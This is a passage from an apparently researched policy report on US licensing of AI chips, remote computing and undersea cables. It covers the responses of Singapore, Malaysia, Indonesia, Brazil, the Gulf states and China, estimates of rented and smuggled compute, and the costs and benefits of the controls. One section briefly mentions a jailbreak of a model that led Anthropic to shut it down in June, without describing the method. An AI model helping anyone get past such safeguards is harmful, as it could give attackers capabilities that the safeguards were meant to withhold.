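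Singapore has gone furthest to accommodate the United States. On 17 November two ministries said they were studying the rule and looking for ways to give Singapore companies "trusted access" to chips. They also said they do not condone companies using Singapore to get round other countries' laws, including export controls (The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then said his government was working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", and his deputy said the government was reviewing its own regulations. Few governments would invite another state to enforce its law on their territory. An American official praised Singapore's cooperation and said it could set the standard for "trusted AI data centres" (CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*).

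Singapore's authorities complained on 12 November that American officials had given them "limited information or assistance" in a 2025 investigation of companies including Megaspeed, a cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China.

Singapore's own companies still have to apply for licences. Singtel, the national telecom company, runs an AI service for customers in Singapore, mostly public bodies and research agencies. It plans to work with the government to get American clearance for its chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*.

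Indonesia's response was more guarded. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, told The Jakarta Post that the country was non-aligned and used the chips in accordance with international law (*RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs*, 2026). Ten days later she announced three steps: the ministries would agree on a common position, the government would strengthen enforcement and the oversight of data centres, and it would discuss the licensing terms with Washington (*AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah*, 2026). She also urged operators to find out who their customers are and what they use the computing for. Operators that did so would know more about their customers' work than most do now.

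Brazil's government set up a task force to measure the rule's effects. On 17 November, Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reported that officials had not ruled out negotiating or challenging the rule. They had not yet decided, and recognised that American control of the chip supply gives Washington a great deal of influence. The Brazilian software association ABES objected that exempting American-owned companies could create unequal competition, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). Brazil can still make the same objection in formal comments to BIS.

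Thailand has at least one of the companies related to Megaspeed that the United States put on its Entity List on 24 November.

### Gulf offers to apply foreign law

Some Gulf states have tried to attract foreign customers by promising to give up some of their legal power over data. In Bahrain, a law of 2018 allows a foreign customer's data in a local data centre to remain under the law of the customer's own country, if the government has approved that country. Saudi Arabia published a broader draft, the Global AI Hub Law, for consultation in April 2025. It proposed three arrangements:

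- A foreign government could run a data centre for its own use under an agreement with Saudi Arabia, much as it runs an embassy.
- A private operator could run a data centre under a foreign state's law, if the two governments agreed.
- A Saudi provider could host a foreign customer's data under the law of an approved foreign state.

Under such a law, a French ministry could keep its records in Riyadh, and a Saudi court could not simply order the operator to hand them over. This would settle which state has authority over the data, but the chips that process it would still need an American licence, on terms that Saudi Arabia does not control. If BIS wanted usage reports, France and Saudi Arabia would have to agree on whether the operator could provide them.

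### When two states' rules meet in one data centre

The closest real case so far involves Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, which rents data centre space in Malaysia. On 12 November, Johari said he had no plans to investigate it. He said he "cannot see what law" the government would use if the company bought chips for its own use in data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Twelve days later, the United States added Speedmatrix to the Entity List. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under American law seriously.

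Malaysia then gave way, and its trade ministry had the national investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host the seven listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services (The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026)). This went beyond the American measure, since an Entity List entry does not by itself stop a landlord from leasing space to a listed company. Such a notice may not give Malaysian officials the law that Johari could not find, but an operator that needs American chips has good reason to follow it anyway.

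The operators could obey both governments by turning Speedmatrix away, because Malaysian law did not oblige them to serve it. In general, when one state permits a rental and another forbids it, the stricter rule prevails. An operator cannot obey both states if one orders it to do what the other forbids.

An EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran and Cuba. In 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions on Bank Melli Iran, Telekom Deutschland ended its telephone and internet contracts with the bank's German branch. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a German court could cancel the termination if Telekom Deutschland had acted to comply with those sanctions, unless this would cause the company disproportionate losses. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States. The EU regulation does not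 cover American chip controls, but another government could pass a similar law that does.

China is the most likely to do so. Its Foreign Ministry called the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*), and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). Under rules from 2021, the Commerce Ministry can forbid Chinese citizens and companies to comply with a foreign measure. China also has a newer regulation against improper foreign jurisdiction. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a bulletin from a Shenzhen trade office, reports that on 19 August 2026 the Justice Ministry applied this regulation to the EU's methods of investigating Chinese entities in a subsidy case about the retailer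 JD.com.

The same argument could arise over customer checks. Suppose a Chinese developer wants to run a restricted model on 800 rented H100s in Malaysia. The data centre needs an American licence because of the chips, and under the October draft the developer might need a Chinese one to send the weights. If BIS asks who owns the developer and what it will use the chips for, and China forbids the developer to answer, BIS will probably refuse the licence. The Malaysian operator then loses the customer despite doing everything its own government asked. China could punish an operator that also runs data centres in Shanghai, but could do little to one with no business in China.

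Companies are already trying to find out whose permission they need. PaleBlueDot, a Californian company, plans a site in South Korea for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu, and lenders want to know whether it needs an American licence. In The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a lawyer in Singapore expects lenders to ask for the licence before releasing money for chips, and operators to require customers to name the actual users and help with licence applications. A contract can set out who pays if a government refuses permission, but it cannot resolve a conflict between the two governments' orders.

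## Do these licences improve security, and what do they cost?

American licensing decisions have kept Chinese companies out of particular cables and made it harder for them to buy advanced chips. There is less public evidence on whether this has made Chinese AI less capable, and almost none on whether it has made the United States safer. Researchers can estimate how many chips a company has, but they can't count the attacks prevented by refusing a licence.

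A Chinese developer that loses access to 10,000 rented chips loses capability only if its next model is later or worse as a result. That won't happen if it soon finds similar chips elsewhere. Even a weaker model makes the United States safer only if it leads to less spying, fewer attacks or a less capable Chinese military.

### Cables that no longer go to Hong Kong

After Team Telecom opposed Pacific Light's Hong Kong connection in June 2020, the owners of three other proposed cables linking Hong Kong to the American mainland or Guam withdrew their FCC applications, all by March 2021. Facebook was a partner in two of the three cables.

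Hong Kong lost these new direct routes but is still connected to the United States. The Asia-America Gateway, a cable that opened in 2009, already linked the two. Traffic from Hong Kong can also pass through Japan, Taiwan or Singapore.

New investment shifted south. In March 2021 Facebook announced two cables, Echo and Bifrost, from North America to Singapore and Indonesia through the Java Sea, with no landing in Hong Kong. American policy probably made this route more attractive, but Facebook also wanted more capacity in Southeast Asia and a path separate from existing cables, so the refusals do not explain the whole change.

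Nobody appears to have published a full account of what the rerouting cost, but some of the delay is known. Google and Facebook had hoped to open Pacific Light in 2018 and did not get their licence until January 2022. Amazon and Facebook dropped their partner China Mobile from one of the other three cables and redesigned it to run from California to the Philippines. They reportedly abandoned the new version after ships had laid most of it.

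There is little public evidence about the spying that the refusals were meant to prevent. No public case appears to show a Chinese company copying traffic from a US-landing cable that it partly owned. In April 2010 China Telecom sent out incorrect routing information, which diverted some traffic for American government and military sites through China for about 18 minutes. Investigators never established whether this was deliberate, and the diversion did not depend on who owned a cable.

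The best-documented Chinese spying on American telecoms did not depend on cable ownership either. In 2024 American officials disclosed that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several large US carriers and obtained customers' call records. Refusing a landing licence would not have stopped these breaches. The refusals still had some value, since a cable owner would have had another way in for 25 years, but they could have provided only limited safety.

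Licensing has even less to do with known damage to cables. The industry counts roughly 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide, and fishing gear and anchors cause most of them. In June 2025 a Taiwanese court jailed the Chinese captain of a cargo ship for deliberately damaging a cable with an anchor, which he could do without a licence.

### Estimates of rented computing

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. The newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

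Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk in spring 2026, estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria listed known or reported projects, gave each a range of possible sizes and allowed for unreported projects. The overall range comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew values from these ranges. Zakaria calls this estimate the most uncertain part of the work.

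King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower limits for the amount China rents. For the upper limit, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025, then subtracted chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that do not rent them out, and computing reserved for American frontier developers. That left about 9 million for anyone to rent. For the lower limit, she added up reported Chinese rentals, which came to about 670,000. She thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit.

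Both estimates rely heavily on the same kind of press reports, so they are less independent than they look. Some of those reports describe very large deals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, mentions a $1.2 billion agreement that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was planning to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. A researcher who counts every announced project may overestimate current use, because planned chips may not have been installed yet.

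### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first takes the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged in indictments and press investigations to have been diverted or gone missing, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the amount each might sell.

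The first method depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10% and 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all 300,000 were real, the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% but 3 million at 10%. Two cases, involving Super Micro servers and Megaspeed, also make up almost 90% of Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, so the estimate would have to change if either turned out to be much smaller than alleged.

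The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both borrowed from its method, so the three estimates, which broadly agree, are not independent.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Rented abroad | 1.03 million H100-equivalents | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| King | Rented abroad | Probably near 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million |
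| Epoch AI | Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| CNAS | Smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |

Trade records provide a rougher check that does not depend on journalists. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, looked at six months of government records and says its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

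### Have the chip controls held Chinese developers back?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to computing equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, including chips they bought lawfully and chips made in China. It estimates that they rented or smuggled just over half of this. A companion ChinaTalk article reached almost the same total by estimating how much computing Chinese AI services need, although its author acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

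Until November 2026, the controls changed where Chinese companies got much of their computing. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* describes Financial Times reporting that these companies steadily moved more training abroad after April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. Zakaria doubts that they can use most of their rented computing for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays should not matter much once the training data is in the same building as the chips, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were already training models in Southeast Asia.

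The controls still seem to have left China with much less computing than it wanted. Epoch AI calculates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that shortages are holding back Chinese developers and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing as the whole Chinese AI industry. A Tencent executive has called the limited supply of chips and computing the company's most severe problem in developing AI.

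This is reasonably good evidence of lost capability, but it does not show how much better Chinese models would be without the controls. Some of the gap would exist anyway, since American companies have more money to spend on chips. Chinese developers have also learned to use computing more efficiently. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper published by a US congressional commission on China, argues that sharing models openly has helped them stay close to the frontier despite their limited computing.

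It is harder to show that limiting capability improves security. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that tried to access restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. A Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military contracts for AI found that almost three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, and its co-signatories cite the study in a letter to Senate leaders supporting the Remote Access Security Act.

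The letter uses this to argue that restricting commercial developers also restricts the army. That is plausible for projects that need a lot of computing. But an army with so many suppliers can give its work to whichever has chips, and many military uses need far fewer chips than a frontier training run.

### The first weeks of the November rule

The rule on remote computing could affect very large contracts. At about 36,000 TPP per B200 (National Law Review, 2026), Tencent's 15,000 chips total 45 times the licence threshold, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips total 108 times the threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing capacity for five to seven years. A data centre that lost such a customer in the second year might have to find another customer to pay for the chips.

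Lenders would worry too. Companies have borrowed about $49 billion against data centres in the region over the past three years, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Q3 Sales Hit $115.8B as Huang Scandal Triggers US Chip Policy*. The figure covers all lending against the data centres, so it measures lenders' exposure to the market rather than the cost of the rule.

No published figures yet appear to show that the rule has reduced contracts, chip sales or construction. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, up 103% from a year earlier, but that quarter ended before the rule took effect. The company forecast at least $130 billion for the next quarter, which suggests it expects other buyers to take any chips that Southeast Asian data centres can't.

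When figures arrive, the rule's effect will be hard to separate from that of Nvidia's own decisions. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that earlier in November, Nvidia told data-centre operators that non-Chinese companies must make up 51% of their business. Nvidia has also stopped reporting sales by billing address, so its accounts would not directly show a drop in sales billed to Singapore.

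The first real test comes after the February 2027 deadline for existing rentals. If BIS approves most applications, Chinese companies may lose little access even if everyone follows the rule. If it refuses most of them, the rule's effect will depend mostly on whether the customers stop training large models or move to smaller, less visible providers.

### What the June shutdown cost

The only detailed public account of a customer's losses comes from Legion, the legal software company that sued the government. According to Business Standard, Legion said it "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously" when Anthropic disabled Fable 5. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", and argued that a company in such a fast-moving field could never regain its lost position.

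Legion had good reason to describe the damage in strong terms, because courts are much more likely to suspend a government order when the harm is irreparable. Business Standard gives no figure for the damage. Legion had lost its best tool but could still use Anthropic's other models. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published the total cost in refunds, lost sales or interrupted work.

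The benefit is just as hard to measure. The shutdown kept everyone outside Anthropic from using Fable for more than two weeks. But if GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws, as Anthropic claimed, an attacker would have lost very little capability. The government has published no evidence that anyone had used the jailbreak in an attack or was about to. The pause may have helped mainly by giving Anthropic time to strengthen the safeguards before access resumed.

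### How far behind are the open-weight models?

An attacker could also switch to a model with published weights. In mid-June, while Fable was still switched off, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, has measured how far the leading Chinese open-weight models trail American ones. National Law Review reports two of its results:

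- In May 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.
- In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that had come out about six months earlier.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 may have narrowed the gap further. When it was released in July, it ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights later that month. But one coding leaderboard is weaker evidence than CAISI's overall comparison, and American companies have released stronger models since.

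A six-month gap means that cutting off the best closed model sets a capable user back by about that long. The delay could matter a great deal if the newest model can find security flaws that older ones miss, because software companies could use the time to fix them. It matters much less if the older model is good enough for the attack. The gap may also be larger than average in hacking or biology, the skills that governments worry about most, so they would need to measure those separately before deciding that a cut-off was worth the disruption.

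Alibaba, which makes the popular open-weight Qwen models, has trained recent models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If the November rule makes that training harder, future open-weight models may fall further behind closed American ones. Cutting off access to a closed American model would then achieve more, because the open-weight substitutes would be weaker.

### The case for delay and bargaining power

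Supporters of licensing can argue that it helps even if it only delays Chinese developers, because a delay of several months lets American companies and agencies use each new capability first, particularly for defence. Because China has few good substitutes for American chips, the delay could last. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

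Licensing also gives the United States bargaining power. A developer that rents chips under an American licence has to consider the consequences of losing access to them, whereas one that owns smuggled chips does not. The threat of losing access has already influenced other governments, including those of Malaysia and Singapore in November.

These two benefits conflict, though. BIS delays Chinese developers by refusing licences, but it keeps power over them by granting licences that it could later revoke. If it refuses nearly everyone, it has few licences it can threaten to revoke.

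The H20 dispute suggests that this bargaining power is smaller than it looks, because a threat to withhold chips is less effective when the other government is willing to go without them. The United States imposed a licence requirement on the chip in April 2025 and reversed its position in July. China then restricted imports of the H20, so the reversal alone did not restore Nvidia's old market.

The United States may also delay security measures to protect its relations with China. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting late on Nvidia chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

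The case for delay would be much weaker if Chinese companies lost most of their large rentals of computing power abroad in 2027 and, a year or two later, CAISI still found their models only six months behind. The claim about bargaining power would be weaker if the United States relaxed its controls again and got no security concession in return.

### The case from lost trust, lost sales and substitution

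Critics can answer that each cut-off gives customers a reason not to depend on American suppliers. A French bank that lost access to Fable overnight might build its next product on an open-weight model, even a slightly worse one. It would then have less reason to return when Fable became available again. Luong describes how this shift could build on itself, as more users adapt and improve Chinese open-weight models and the improvements attract further users. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models based on Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

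Sales losses can also be large. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge after the April 2025 restriction on the H20 because it had chips and commitments for a market it could no longer supply. When Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, Huawei also gains customers, revenue and practical experience it would otherwise have struggled to get.

So far, the financial evidence does not support the more alarming versions of this argument. Nvidia's charge was less than 5% of its current quarterly revenue. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That comparison misses some of the damage, because a company that downloads Qwen for free adds little to Alibaba's revenue but may have stopped paying an American provider.

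A better test would be what customers outside the United States and China do when their contracts come up for renewal. If they keep buying American computing and models at about the same rate as American customers, the June shutdown probably did little lasting harm to trust. The claim about faster substitution would be wrong, at least for chips, if Huawei's output keeps shrinking relative to Nvidia's through 2028 and Chinese developers still try to rent American chips whenever they can.
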